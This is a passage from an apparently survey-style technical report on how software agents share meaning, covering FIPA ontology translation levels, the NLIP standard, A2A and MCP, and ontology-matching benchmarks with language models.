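4. A finds an agent that can translate between $O_1$ and one of B's ontologies, and sends its messages through that agent.

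In another scenario, a seller invites offers using an ontology for wholesale products, but a customer's agent supports only a simpler ontology for selling products. The customer's agent learns from an Ontology Agent that the wholesale ontology extends the simpler one, and asks the seller whether they can use the simpler one instead, so neither programmer has to anticipate which ontology the other will choose.

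The procedure is sensible when the agents have detected a problem. FIPA says that the second method guarantees a shared ontology if the search finds an agent, but this also depends on that agent's entry being correct. But if both agents name $O_1$ and use one of its terms differently, the first method appears to succeed, so neither agent starts a search.

### The levels of relation between ontologies

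FIPA defines six relations between ontologies. Four of them are directional, so a translation from French to English may lose nothing while the reverse loses a great deal.

| Level | Definition | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | $O_1$ contains every symbol in $O_2$ and preserves the relations between them | An agent that knows $O_1$ can also handle messages in $O_2$ |
| Identical | Both have the same vocabulary, axioms and representation language, like two copies of a file, though their names may differ | Agents can use either one |
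| Equivalent | Both have the same vocabulary and axioms, but perhaps different representation languages | Agents need to convert only the notation |
| Strongly translatable | The source's whole vocabulary has a translation, its axioms hold in the target, and the translation neither loses information nor introduces inconsistency | Any message can pass in this direction |
| Weakly translatable | Some information may be lost, but the translation introduces no inconsistency | Messages about the shared part can pass |
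| Approximately translatable | Some information may be lost, and some relations or constraints may no longer hold | Messages can pass, but the receiver may draw wrong conclusions |

Most of the levels form a chain, each implying the next. Identical ontologies are also equivalent, and equivalent ones are strongly translatable in both directions. Strong translatability implies weak, and weak implies approximate. Each level therefore sets only a minimum, so a cautious designer could truthfully register a perfect translation as approximate.

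FIPA illustrates extension with an ontology in which apples, lemons and oranges are fruits. A second ontology adds the class "citrus", a kind of fruit that includes lemons and oranges. The original statements all remain true, because every citrus is a fruit.

#### The fruit example

To illustrate weak translatability, FIPA translates a small French ontology of fruit into an even smaller English one:

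| French concept | English concept |
|---|---|
| Fruit | Fruit |
| Pomme | Apple |
| Citron | Lemon |
| Orange | Orange |
| Agrume (citrus) | None |
| Poire (pear) | None |
| Pamplemousse (grapefruit) | None |

Four of the seven French concepts have an English counterpart, and the other three are lost. The translation introduces no contradictions, since lemons and oranges are still fruits, but the English ontology has no narrower class that groups them.

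Suppose a French agent is ordering every kind of citrus. A translator could replace "agrume" with "fruit", which adds apples to the order. It could also list lemons and oranges, which leaves out grapefruit, or refuse to translate. FIPA allows a weak translation to simplify terms but does not specify how. The directory entry gives only the source, the target and the level, so the French agent can find out that something may be lost but not whether its order is affected. It would have to ask about the individual terms.

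FIPA illustrates strong translatability with a translation from an English ontology to a French one. The English ontology now has citrus and pears, but still no grapefruit, and all six of its concepts have French counterparts. FIPA concludes that every property in the English ontology also holds in the French one.

This is true if the English ontology says only that lemons and oranges are citrus. But FIPA describes a citrus there as "either a Lemon or an Orange". If that list is complete, it doesn't hold in French, where an "agrume" can also be a grapefruit. An English agent that ordered all citrus would then also receive grapefruit, although the translation was supposed to lose nothing. FIPA's definition rules this out by requiring the source's axioms to hold in the target, but the example shows how easily a designer could assign the wrong level.

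#### The coriander example

FIPA illustrates approximate translatability with coriander in two imagined ontologies, one for Chinese cooking and one for European cooking. The Chinese ontology classifies coriander as a kind of parsley because cooks use the leaves, while the European one classifies it as a kind of pepper because cooks use the seeds. Both use the word "coriander" for the same plant, but some of the plant's properties in one ontology do not hold in the other.

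FIPA considers the translation useful anyway, because the plant is the same. Whether that is enough depends on the task. A botanist's agent could still look up where coriander grows. But if a restaurant's agent ordered 200 grams for a salad, a supplier's agent with the European ontology might send seeds. The word is in the supplier's ontology, so its agent has no reason to reply `not-understood`. The only warning is the level in the directory, which the restaurant's agent would have to check before ordering.

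### Declared losses and unchecked declarations

The levels give an agent a chance to discover that a translation loses meaning before relying on it. If someone had compared the sales and billing agents' ontologies and registered them as approximately translatable, the sales agent could have learned that "active customer" was risky and sent its 12-month condition in full. A plain-language order to "all active customers" gives the sales agent no such warning.

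The warning is reliable only if the ontologies were compared correctly, and FIPA did not require anyone to check the comparison. In one of FIPA's own scenarios, a designer has an American ontology called `car-product` and a complete French translation called `voiture`. The designer declares the two equivalent, and a French Ontology Agent passes this on to anyone who asks. But FIPA defines equivalent ontologies as having the same vocabulary, so these two should count as strongly translatable in both directions. An agent that took the declaration literally would convert only the notation and send English terms to a French agent, which would probably reply `not-understood` because it would not know the words. If two ontologies both contained "coriander" but used it differently, a wrong level would go unnoticed because the receiving agent would recognize the word.

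Automatic checks could have caught some errors but not all. An annex to the specification, by the ontology researcher Nicola Guarino, explains why. Let $M_A$ be all the interpretations of the vocabulary that satisfy agent A's ontology, and let $I_A$ be those that A's designers actually intend. Axioms rarely exclude every unintended interpretation, so $I_A$ is usually only a part of $M_A$. The same applies to agent B. The agents can agree only if their intended interpretations overlap, but it is possible that

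$$M_A \cap M_B \neq \emptyset \quad\text{while}\quad I_A \cap I_B = \emptyset.$$

For example, if the sales and billing ontologies contained only the rule that every active customer is a customer, a program would find no conflict between them, even though their designers have different groups in mind. Guarino therefore advises designers to agree on one top-level ontology of very general concepts, such as time and event, before they connect local ones. He concedes that nobody had yet built a satisfactory one.

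People often had to decide which level applied, as Obitko notes in *Relations between Ontologies* (2007). Software could store their decisions and infer others from them, for instance that two identical ontologies are also strongly translatable.

### What developers built

*Implementation of FIPA Ontology Service*, by Suguri, Kodama and colleagues, gives the clearest account of a working Ontology Agent. They released their software in 1999, and in 2001 they knew of no other implementation. The agent stored the relations between ontologies in a database and could answer questions about them. It supported everything in the specification except the `translate` action, and its directory entry listed it as unable to translate. It could therefore tell another agent that two ontologies were weakly translatable, but could not translate between them.

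Suguri and colleagues tested the service on an online shopping mall that combined several databases. A programmer new to ontologies adapted it with modest effort, taking 38.5 hours, nearly half of them for preparation, and writing or changing about 600 lines of code. The benefits were also modest. Adding another database took about as long with the ontology as without it, though the researchers had lost the exact figures. The service often added more than ten seconds to the time a customer needed to browse the catalogue, partly because software bugs had forced the researchers to switch off most of Java's optimisations. The researchers suspected that the application was too small, or the task unsuitable, for the advantages to show.

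Vecchiola, Grosso and Boccalatte also followed FIPA's design when they added an ontology service to their own agent platform, as described in *Integrating Ontology Support within AgentService*. But FIPA required working implementations from different developers before a specification could become a standard, and in 2001 the Ontology Service was still experimental.

In *Ontology Work Plan*, Charlton and Greenwood (2001) proposed that FIPA reopen the specification to address messages that use several ontologies. A sender could list more than one in the `ontology` parameter, but FIPA had not specified how to relate them within the content. If a message named both cooking ontologies, for example, the receiver could not tell which kind of coriander the sender meant. Charlton and Greenwood planned a year of work, including a comparative test of tools for handling several ontologies.

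In a FIPA message, the `ontology` parameter was a name that the sender could omit and the receiver did not have to look up. FIPA clearly intended it to be more than a label, because an agent could use the name with the Ontology Service to find definitions, related ontologies and possibly a translator. However, the service was optional and did not apply to ontologies that existed only in program code. For agents without access to an Ontology Agent, the criticism that the parameter was only a label is largely fair.

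### Open networks and the end of FIPA

The Agentcities network tested FIPA's standards outside the laboratory. More than 100 organisations in 20 countries took part in related projects, and around 2002 the network had 40 registered agent platforms, 30 of which ran regularly. Its organisers chose FIPA-ACL for messages and DAML+OIL, a web-based ontology language, for definitions. They did not assume that all agents shared a common context.

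Willmott and colleagues acknowledged that this was far from automatic understanding. The first of their four milestones was to let developers define the precise meaning of any message while designing a system. They thought research had achieved this only in isolated demonstrations with very limited domains. Many agents generated messages from code that programmers had written specifically for them, so the meanings remained implicit. Willmott and colleagues expected communication on the network to be "fragmented, inconsistent" at first and to need considerable human intervention.

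They also reported that neither researchers nor industry had widely adopted even the best-known frameworks, including FIPA-ACL. Their technical complaints may partly explain this. Reasoning with full FIPA-SL was intractable, and FIPA's conversation protocols often defined the performatives differently than FIPA defined them on their own. A company with a few simple messages could avoid these difficulties by programming the meanings directly. In 1998, Singh had observed that agents from different vendors could not communicate, and he saw a conflict between the need for a standard and developers' wish for their own dialects. These observations come from people who worked on the technology, and they are not evidence of how companies made their decisions.

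Several agent platforms adopted FIPA's message language and its rules for managing agents, but the standards never gained the commercial support FIPA had hoped for. The organisation dissolved in 2005, and an IEEE standards committee took its place.

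## NLIP, a standard that leaves each agent its own ontology

FIPA expected two agents in conversation to use the same ontology, and it designed an optional service for those that did not. The designers of the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), who come from IBM, Red Hat, Cisco and several universities, among other places, dropped that expectation. They started from the problem of needing too many mobile apps. *An Overview of the Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (Aiyagari, Babu et al., 2025) describes an academic who has to install a new app for each city's trains, each conference and each hotel. It proposes a single application that deals with all of these businesses in ordinary language. NLIP doesn't require a vocabulary agreed in advance, because one can't be arranged with every business a user might someday need.

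Ecma International, a standards body in Geneva, approved NLIP in December 2025. The core document is ECMA-430, and companion standards cover security and the network connections that carry the messages.

### The fields of an NLIP message

An NLIP message is a short JSON object, meaning a set of named values. The core standard, Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), defines these fields:

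| Field | Required | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| MessageType | No | "control" for matters such as policies and settings; any other value marks ordinary data |
| Format | Yes | Text, token, structured, binary, location or generic |
| Subformat | Yes | A refinement of the format, such as the language of a text |
| Content | Yes | The content itself |
| Submessages | No | An ordered list of further parts, each with its own format, subformat and content |
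| Label | No | A free string attached to a submessage, such as a sequence number |

The sales agent's order to the billing agent would look like this:

```json
{
  "format": "text",
  "subformat": "english",
  "content": "Send the renewal offer to all active customers."
}
```

That is a complete and valid message, but it has no counterpart to FIPA's `ontology` parameter. The closest field is the subformat, which identifies the language as English but not which definition of "active" the sender is using. The message has no performative either. MessageType only separates questions about an agent's settings from everything else, so an order to write to customers and a question about how many customers there are both count as data. A sender could put "request" in that field, but ECMA-430 leaves the interpretation of any value except "control" to the receiver.

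Developers who want a shared ontology can add one. The "generic" format is for extensions that both sides support, and "structured" content can be JSON that follows an agreed schema. Aiyagari and colleagues also say that a client too weak to run a language model may request that the server use a limited vocabulary. This vocabulary is in effect a small shared ontology, though ECMA-430 has no procedure for agreeing on one.

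The standard contains a small example of meaning changing between versions. In the draft that Aiyagari and colleagues describe, a true-or-false field named `control` marked control messages. The final standard replaced it with MessageType, but one of its mandatory rules still applies to messages whose "control field" is "set to true". A human reader can guess what the rule now means, but a program looking for the old field wouldn't find it in the new format.

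### Translation into a local structure

The committee behind the standard explains its design in a set of slides, Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026). With most protocols, the sender, the message and the receiver all have to use the same structure. NLIP assumes instead that each party will translate the message into a structure of its own. The slides illustrate this with an agent that gives its network address:

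| | Typical protocol | NLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's structure | host: localhost, port: 8000 | host: localhost, port: 8000 |
| Message | host: localhost, port: 8000 | "I am running on port 8000 locally" |
| Receiver's structure | host: localhost, port: 8000 | url: localhost:8000 |

The committee compares this translation to `htons` and `ntohs` "on steroids". These standard functions convert a number between a machine's byte order and the network's. Each function exactly reverses the other, so if one machine sends 8000, the other receives 8000. But when one model writes a sentence and another interprets it, nothing guarantees that the second model's interpretation will match what the first meant.

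Even the simple example needs some interpretation. "Localhost" means "this machine", so if the receiver runs on a different machine from the sender, the address it stored points to the receiver's own machine. A typical protocol that sent the word "localhost" would have the same problem. NLIP might do better, since a language model given the message's origin could resolve "locally" to the sender's machine and store that address.

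The committee says that fixed structures make an interface rigid, complicate version upgrades and limit extension. For example, if a taxi firm with a conventional interface starts to require the number of passengers, it must either reject bookings from old apps or guess the number. With NLIP, its server can send the question "How many passengers?" and an app written years earlier can pass it on to its user.

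The advantage applies mainly to new information. If the firm redefines "fare" to exclude tolls, an old client will still accept a fare of $15. ECMA-430 has no field for the version of a definition, so the client gets no sign of the change. Ecma International says in its announcement that this kind of translation lets agents using different technologies "interoperate seamlessly", but in this case the exchange would go through without an error and the customer would pay more than expected.

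### Two registrations

The slides also give two examples of how a conversation might handle missing or misread information. In both, an agent registers with a registrar, a directory service that stores each agent's name, its address and whether its operations are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not. A caller that receives no reply can safely repeat an idempotent request.

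Agent B introduces itself as "idempotent B" and gives its address. The registrar's language model misreads this and stores False for idempotency. The registrar then restates the whole record and asks whether B does not support idempotency. B replies that it does support it, and the registrar changes the value to True.

Agent A belongs to an older version of the system that has no idempotency field, so it gives only its name and address. The registrar puts an X in the field, apparently as a placeholder, and asks whether A's operations are idempotent. A replies, "I can not interpret your message." The registrar stores False and tells A that it has the right name and address and does not support idempotency. A replies, "That is correct."

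| | Agent B | Agent A |
|---|---|---|
| First value stored | False | X |
| What the agent had told the registrar | That it is idempotent | Nothing about idempotency |
| Response to the read-back | Correction | Confirmation |
| Final value | True | False |

The read-back works for agent B. The registrar restated the value it had got wrong, B detected the mistake, and the registrar's model interpreted the correction correctly. It probably helped that "I support idempotency" is clearer than "idempotent B", which could be taken for a name.

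### How much agent A's confirmation is worth

Agent A confirmed a statement about idempotency shortly after failing to interpret a question about it. The statement's wording may have been easier to interpret, or A may have checked its name and address, found both correct and accepted the rest.

A's answer might even have been true in a different sense. The slide describes A as not supporting the idempotency field, which is a fact about its data, but the registrar had asked about its operations. A service that only looks up train times is idempotent even if it doesn't support that field.

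The value of the confirmation depends on whether A would have objected to a false statement. Let $I$ mean that A's operations are idempotent, and let $c$ mean that A confirms they are not. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\neg I \mid c)}{P(I \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid \neg I)}{P(c \mid I)} \times \frac{P(\neg I)}{P(I)}.$$

The first fraction on the right measures how strongly the confirmation counts as evidence. An agent that understands the question might confirm a true statement 95% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. The fraction is then 19, and a registrar that began with even odds can be 95% sure that A is not idempotent. If A doesn't understand the word, it is as likely to confirm a false statement as a true one, so the fraction is 1 and the registrar's odds don't change.

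The registry is arguably worse after the exchange. Someone who saw the X could tell that information was missing, but the False looks like an answer from A. A's reply that it couldn't interpret the message made the loss of meaning explicit to both agents, but the registrar then recorded it as False, and any agent that consults the directory later will see only that value.

The error here would probably do little harm, because False is the cautious value. A client that reads it won't automatically repeat a failed request, so it may miss a reply. Other fields have no such safe default. Suppose a hotel's agent can't interpret a question about cancellation fees, and the registrar records that there are none. A guest who relies on that record may then have to pay a fee.

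The registrar could have kept "unknown" as a possible value. It could also have asked the question without the technical term, for instance "If I send you the same request twice, does the second one change anything?" A language-model agent can easily rephrase a question this way, which a KQML agent with its fixed set of replies could not do.

A question in plain words would have improved agent B's read-back too. Some programmers say that a service "supports idempotency" if it recognises repeated requests by a key the client attaches. If B meant this and the registrar meant that clients can safely repeat any request, both would accept the value True. A client that then repeated a payment without a key could pay twice.

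### What ECMA-430 requires of an agent

The committee's slides show the registrar reading back what it has stored, but Ecma International did not make this a duty in ECMA-430. The standard has a clause on mandatory exchanges, with these main rules:

- A server must respond to a client's initial request with an NLIP message.
- An agent that receives a token, a string used for purposes such as identifying a conversation, must return it unchanged unless the agent created the token itself.
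- An agent must answer a control message with another control message.
- A client that wants to upload a large file by a more efficient route must ask the server for an address, and the server should reply with one.

An agent therefore has to repeat tokens exactly, but only the agent that created a token can interpret it. An agent doesn't have to repeat or restate anything it has interpreted.

ECMA-430 also has no general equivalent of FIPA's `not-understood`. It recommends but doesn't require that an agent receiving code in a programming language it doesn't support say so in a text reply. The recommendation doesn't cover English sentences, so when agent A said it couldn't interpret the registrar's question, it did more than the standard required.

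Ecma International's *Explanatory guide to the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), also known as TR/113, is a separate technical report that gives examples and explains the design philosophy. It does not define a standard, and the standards take precedence if they conflict with it. The report could therefore encourage developers to use read-backs but not require them.

A requirement to confirm wouldn't help much unless it also specified what to confirm. In an example from Aiyagari and colleagues, a customer orders a taxi from a Holiday Inn to a railway station. The firm quotes a fare of $15 and an arrival time of 15 minutes and asks the customer to accept, but doesn't restate either location. If its model had swapped the pickup and destination, the fare would probably have been about the same, so the customer would have accepted and the taxi would have gone to the station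 to pick them up.

The customer's message makes such a mistake easier to make. It describes the pickup location as the one "listed first in submessages", but the first submessage is a conversation token, followed by the hotel and then the station. A language model would probably skip the token, but a program that followed the sentence literally would take the token as the pickup location. The final standard added the Label field, which a developer could use to mark the hotel as "pickup".

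### The case for leaving out the ontology

The best argument for NLIP is that language models already share a large implicit ontology that nobody had to write. Developers train them on much the same books and web pages, so two models from different companies have probably both learned what a port, a refund and a railway station are.

In some ways, ordinary usage fixes meaning better than a formal ontology does, because it rules out many interpretations that an ontology's designers would not have thought to exclude. The DARPA researchers' partial definition of "above", for example, allowed agents to swap it with "below". A model trained on millions of sentences containing both words is very unlikely to do that.

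But common training helps much less with a term like "active customer". The training text describes some companies that count 30 days and others that count 12 months, so two models may know the same definitions and choose different ones. Researchers have also found that similar models can apply the same term to different cases. NLIP doesn't ensure that the models are similar, since Ecma International explicitly allows each side to use its own model.

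NLIP agents can also ask each other about anything that can be put into words, and researchers have measured gains from clarification. An agent using KQML or FIPA-ACL had no ready way to ask whether a price included tolls unless a programmer had anticipated the question.

Cost is another argument for NLIP. Yuan and colleagues attribute the limited adoption of earlier standards to their complexity, the cost of maintaining ontologies and their poor fit with modern web interfaces. A small taxi firm is unlikely to help write a transport ontology. Without NLIP, it would probably build an app with its own definitions, and a customer's agent might not be able to communicate with it at all. With NLIP, they could communicate and would usually understand each other, which is a considerable improvement.

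### Problems that conversation does not solve

An agent can only ask about something it has noticed. The registrar asked agent A about idempotency because it had an empty field. The billing agent's context supplies the 30 days, so its filter has no empty field and the agent would have no obvious reason to ask what "active" means.

Interpretations can also vary from one occasion to the next. A conventional program that misreads a field usually does so the same way each time, so a developer can find the error with a test. A language model may interpret a sentence correctly during testing and differently a month later, after someone has changed the prompt. Yuan and colleagues similarly warn that a model might misread a performative, mistaking a proposal for a statement of fact. If one NLIP agent writes "We could send the offers on Friday", the other has to infer from the wording alone whether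 this is a suggestion or a plan.

Ecma International also proposes NLIP as a bridge between groups of agents that use other protocols, and expects that translation with a language model will be "relatively easy". But some of those protocols already have precise terms that both sides share, and translating them into ordinary language can remove that shared meaning. A2A, for example, distinguishes between a task that failed, one that somebody cancelled and one that the agent rejected. If a bridge turned all three into "The task did not go through", the agents on the other side would have to guess which it was.

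Agents could also avoid a common data model by comparing their definitions before they start work. Janz and López (2026), in *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems*, propose this for agents that manage communication networks. Each agent would make explicit the ontology that is implicit in its data model. These agents would also converse in natural language, but they would have explicit ontologies to compare. If the sales and billing agents did this, they might bring up the figures 12 and 30 before anyone sent an order. The proposal is an early draft that describes a possible direction.

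### How A2A and MCP describe skills and tools

The more established protocols also rely on natural language for meaning, but with more structure around it. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. It treats the other agent as opaque, so a client cannot see that agent's model, memory or tools (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The client instead reads an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent and its skills.

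Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description, tags and example requests. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the agent's own description as human-readable text that helps users and other agents understand the agent's purpose, and gives the example of an agent "that helps users with recipes and cooking". Such a description is enough to find a cooking agent, but not to tell whether the agent uses "coriander" to mean the leaves or the seeds.

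A2A is much stricter about format than about meaning. According to Ghumare, a client must state which version of the protocol it uses, and an agent that doesn't support that version returns a specific error. But if the billing agent's developer changed what "active" means and left the skill's description alone, the developer would break no rule of the protocol. The card includes the agent's version number, so a careful client could notice an update if the developer had changed that number.

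The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects a model to tools such as databases and search services. Each tool has a name, an optional description and a schema for its inputs. The documentation for its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `get_weather`, which requires a location, described as "City name or zip code". The schema would reject a list of numbers but accept "Springfield", even though several cities have that name.

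MCP tools can also carry optional hints about how they behave. *What Changed in MCP Protocol Release 2025-11-25?* (mcpservers-dev.pages.dev) lists one called `idempotentHint`. Agent B's developer could have set this field directly, so the registrar would not have had to interpret "idempotent B". Everyone who uses the field must still understand idempotency in the same way, but they can look up one definition in the specification, so MCP has a shared ontology in this small area.

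The July 2026 version also dropped sessions from the protocol, so each request is now independent. For developers who need to keep information between requests, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project recommends having the tool issue a handle, which the model passes back each time. A definition that two programs agreed on in one request therefore carries over to the next only if a developer arranges it.

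Yuan and colleagues rated MCP as having little or no support for clarification, shared context or verification. Only Agora and PXP had explicit support for all three. The review did not cover NLIP. By the same criteria, NLIP would probably receive little credit for verification and some for shared context, because it has conversation tokens.

Yuan and colleagues describe such gaps as a form of technical debt, work that a designer skips now and somebody else has to do later. Their example is two agents that define a "non-performing loan" differently. A bank's developers might fix the problem in one prompt, but the fix won't reach another company's agent.

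Some protocols in the review are meant to restore part of what KQML and FIPA had. LMOS, from the Eclipse open-source community, can link an action such as `book_flight` to a formal travel ontology. In PXP, each agent sends a prediction and an explanation, and the other agent compares both with its own before accepting or rejecting them. This tests understanding more thoroughly than just replying "That is correct".

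Agora agents start in ordinary language and can then write a document specifying the fields, units and permitted values they have agreed on. Later messages refer to the document by a hash, a short code computed from its text. Any change to the text changes the hash, so the agents can't unknowingly use different versions, as they could with a KQML ontology name. They can still interpret the same text differently if it leaves a term such as "active customers" undefined.

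## How accurately programs and language models map one ontology to another

The billing agent has to match "active customers" to one of its own concepts before it can act on the renewal order. Researchers have long studied a better-defined version of this task, called ontology matching. A program receives two complete ontologies and looks for pairs of corresponding concepts, and the researchers check its answers against an answer key.

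### Alignments and their scores

An alignment is a list of correspondences between two ontologies. Each one consists of a concept from either side and the relation between them. FIPA's levels of translatability describe whole ontologies, whereas an alignment can record that two ontologies agree on "invoice" and differ on "active customer". van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues (2007), in *Ontology negotiation in heterogeneous multi-agent systems*, define five possible relations by comparing the concepts' extensions:

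| Relation of A to B | What it means |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | A and B cover the same cases |
| Narrower | B covers every case of A, and others too |
| Broader | A covers every case of B, and others too |
| Overlapping | They share some cases, and each has cases of its own |
| Disjoint | They share no cases |

The sales agent's "active customer" is broader than the billing agent's because it includes anyone who bought in the last 12 months, while the billing agent's includes only those who bought in the last 30 days.

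Researchers usually score an alignment by its precision $P$, the share of the program's correspondences that are correct, and its recall $R$, the share of the key's correspondences that the program found. The F-score combines them:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a program compares the company's two ontologies and gives these answers:

| Sales concept | Billing concept | Key | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
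| Customer | Account holder | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Invoice | Bill | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Region | Territory | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Refund | Credit | Equivalent | No answer |
| Active customer | Active customer | Broader | Equivalent |

Three of the program's four answers are correct, so its precision is 0.75. It found three of the five correspondences in the key, so its recall is 0.6 and its F-score is 0.67. If the researchers ignore the relation and check only whether the program paired the right concepts, they also count as correct the answer that made 3,100 customers lose their offer, and precision rises to 1, recall to 0.8 and the F-score to 0.89.

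### When "broader" is marked as "equivalent"

A translator that finds no entry for "refund" can stop and ask. For "active customer", it finds an entry marked "equivalent", so it replaces one concept with the other and continues. The label "broader" would have indicated that the concepts differ in scope, as FIPA's levels were meant to indicate differences between whole ontologies.

The wrong entry does no harm in some messages, which makes it harder to discover. If the billing agent reports that a customer is active, the sales agent can safely believe it. If the sales agent reports that a customer is active, the statement is false by the billing agent's definition for 3,100 of the 4,000 customers. Statements about all active customers are safe only from the sales agent to the billing agent. If the sales agent reports that all active customers have received an offer, the billing agent's 900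 have received it too, but the same report from the billing agent would mislead the sales agent. A developer who tested the mapping only with the billing agent's reports on individual customers would never see it fail.

### How agents negotiated mappings before language models

In the 2000s, several groups tried to let agents work out mappings between their ontologies at run time. Bailin and Truszkowski's *Ontology negotiation between intelligent information agents* proposed this for agents that manage information. *Ontologies for Agents*, a collection edited by Tamma, Cranefield and colleagues (2005), includes one method that merges two ontologies by adding rules to connect their terms, and another in which each agent keeps a translation table for its neighbours.

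van Diggelen and colleagues built a system called ANEMONE and tested it with agents for four news providers. The providers sorted their articles differently and changed their topics from time to time (Yahoo had one called "Asian Tsunami Disaster"), so nobody could prepare all the mappings in advance. Each agent collected about 200 articles per topic and trained text classifiers to recognise its own topics. In one logged exchange, Yahoo's agent has an article filed under "NBA" for the agent of another provider, Moreover, which has no such topic:

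1. Yahoo's agent sends the article under "Sports", a concept both agents already know, and marks the label as approximate.
2. Moreover's agent has more specific topics that might apply, so it asks for a more precise label.
3. Yahoo's agent sends "NBA", which Moreover's agent doesn't know.
4. Yahoo's agent defines NBA as a kind of sports news. This doesn't settle how it relates to Moreover's "Basketball".
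5. Yahoo's agent sends examples of articles that belong under NBA and articles that do not.
6. Moreover's agent runs its own classifiers on them. The one for Basketball accepts all the NBA articles and about half of the others, so the agent concludes that Basketball is the broader concept.
7. It files the article under Basketball and replies "OK".

ANEMONE avoids the misunderstanding in the renewal order because it adds each agent's name to that agent's concepts. The billing agent would receive something like "sales:active-customer" and treat it as an unknown term, even though it has its own concept called "active customer". A language model that reads "active customer" in a sentence sees no prefix marking the term as another agent's.

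Learning from examples was less dependable. The agents' classifiers made mistakes, so van Diggelen and colleagues used tolerant thresholds. An agent called two concepts equivalent if its classifier accepted at least 75% of the positive examples and rejected at least 75% of the negative ones. It called them disjoint if the classifier accepted 40% or fewer of the positive examples. Reuters' "Science" classifier accepted 76% of Yahoo's science articles, just above the threshold, so the agent recorded the topics as equivalent. Moreover's agent concluded that Yahoo's "Sports" was disjoint from both tennis and boxing. The researchers thought this was probably wrong, but noted that Yahoo's sports feed might not have covered tennis.

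The 40% threshold gives the wrong result whenever one concept is a small part of another. If the sales agent explained "active customer" with a representative sample, the billing agent would accept 22.5% of the positive examples (900 out of 4,000) and none of the negative ones. It would correctly conclude under strict rules that its own concept was narrower, but under the news agents' thresholds it would conclude that the two concepts shared no customers.

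van Diggelen and colleagues prove that if the receiver replies "OK", it has understood the message as precisely as its own ontology allows. The proof assumes that the mappings are correct, however, and Moreover's agent also replied "OK" just after it had recorded sports and tennis as disjoint.

### Language models against older matchers

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matching programs on common data every year since 2004. In 2025 it had 12 sets of tests and 20 participating systems, according to Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*. The best-known test, Anatomy, pairs an ontology of the mouse body with one of the human body and counts only equivalences. The last two columns below follow from the published scores and the number of correspondences each system submitted:

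| System | Method | Precision | Recall | F-score | Wrong pairs | Missed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | Machine learning | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 73 | 105 |
| Agent-OM | Language-model agents | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 57 | 177 |
| LogMapLLM | LogMap plus a language model | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | 48 | 240 |
| LogMap | Names, structure and logic | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 | 116 | 230 |
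| StringEquiv | Identical names only | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | 3 | 573 |

Matcha has the best F-score, but it submitted more wrong pairs than either of the systems that use language models. LogMapLLM may be the better choice for agents designed to ask a question rather than risk a misunderstanding.

LogMapLLM shows most clearly what a language model adds, because it takes an existing matcher, LogMap, and uses a language model only for the pairs LogMap can't decide with confidence. On Anatomy, this more than halved the number of wrong pairs but also lost about ten correct ones. On five pairs of medical ontologies, without training examples, LogMapLLM's F-score was 0.015 to 0.046 higher than LogMap's each time. Agent-OM, which relies much more heavily on language models, was tested on four of those five pairs and scored below LogMap on all of them, with F-scores from 0.211 to 0.753. *Agent-OM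 Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes one version with commercial models and a cheaper one with open-source models.

Identical names are a much more reliable sign of identical meaning in some fields than in others. On Anatomy, 99.7% of the pairs with identical names were correct, compared with 76% in a test on ontologies about organising conferences. Company vocabularies are probably more like the conference ontologies, where each organiser decides what counts as a "participant" or a "review". On the conference test, Agent-OM had an F-score of 0.61, against 0.64 for LogMap and 0.53 for matching identical names.

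People also disagree about some of the conference answers. The OAEI has a second answer key, which counts a pair as correct if at least half of a group of people accepted it. Agent-OM's recall was 0.60 against the experts' original key and 0.72 against this one, so some of the pairs it seemed to miss were ones that most of the group didn't accept either.

Language models can also supply information that an ontology lacks. *GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2025) has a model write a definition of each concept from its name, synonyms and place in the hierarchy, and a later step compares the definitions. This is reasonable for diseases and drugs, which have a large published literature. For "active customer", the model would have to guess the time window, and its definition could make the guess look like a fact.

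### Broader and narrower concepts

In 2025 the OAEI added a test called Beyond Equivalence, in which systems also have to find broader, narrower and overlapping concepts. Half of its data comes from catalogues that companies use to classify products, which often have few exact matches with each other. For one pair, GPC and UNSPSC, only 255 of the 19,620 correspondences in the answer key (1.3%) are equivalences.

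The five systems that the organisers tested did very badly on the product catalogues. The best average F-score was about 0.09, or 0.13 under a measure that gives credit for partly correct relations. OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation* concludes that existing matchers cannot detect relations between concepts that differ in granularity. None of the five systems was built around a language model, so the results don't show how well one would do.

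*AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this point. It tests a program that is given a concept from one ontology and must find the equivalent in another or, if there is none, the closest broader concept. To create cases without an equivalent, the researchers deleted the correct answer from the target ontology and made its parent the new correct answer. The program first retrieves the five most similar concepts. GPT-4.1-mini then looks for an equivalent among them and, if it finds none, searches for a broader concept up to two levels higher. The researchers compared the program with a single prompt that gave the same model the same five candidates.

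| Ontologies | Equivalent found, AgentMap | Closest broader concept found, AgentMap | Closest broader concept found, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy (SNOMED and FMA) | 95.7% | 35.4% | 13.2% |
| Drugs (SNOMED and NCIT) | 98.1% | 37.8% | 2.6% |
| Diseases (NCIT and DOID) | 94.4% | 51.3% | 36.2% |
| Food (HeLiS and FoodOn) | 75.3% | 17.4% | 8.9% |

AgentMap beat AML, an older matcher without a language model, by 5 to 16 percentage points at finding equivalent concepts. The comparison somewhat favours AgentMap, because AML can leave a concept unmatched and the researchers counted every unmatched concept as an error.

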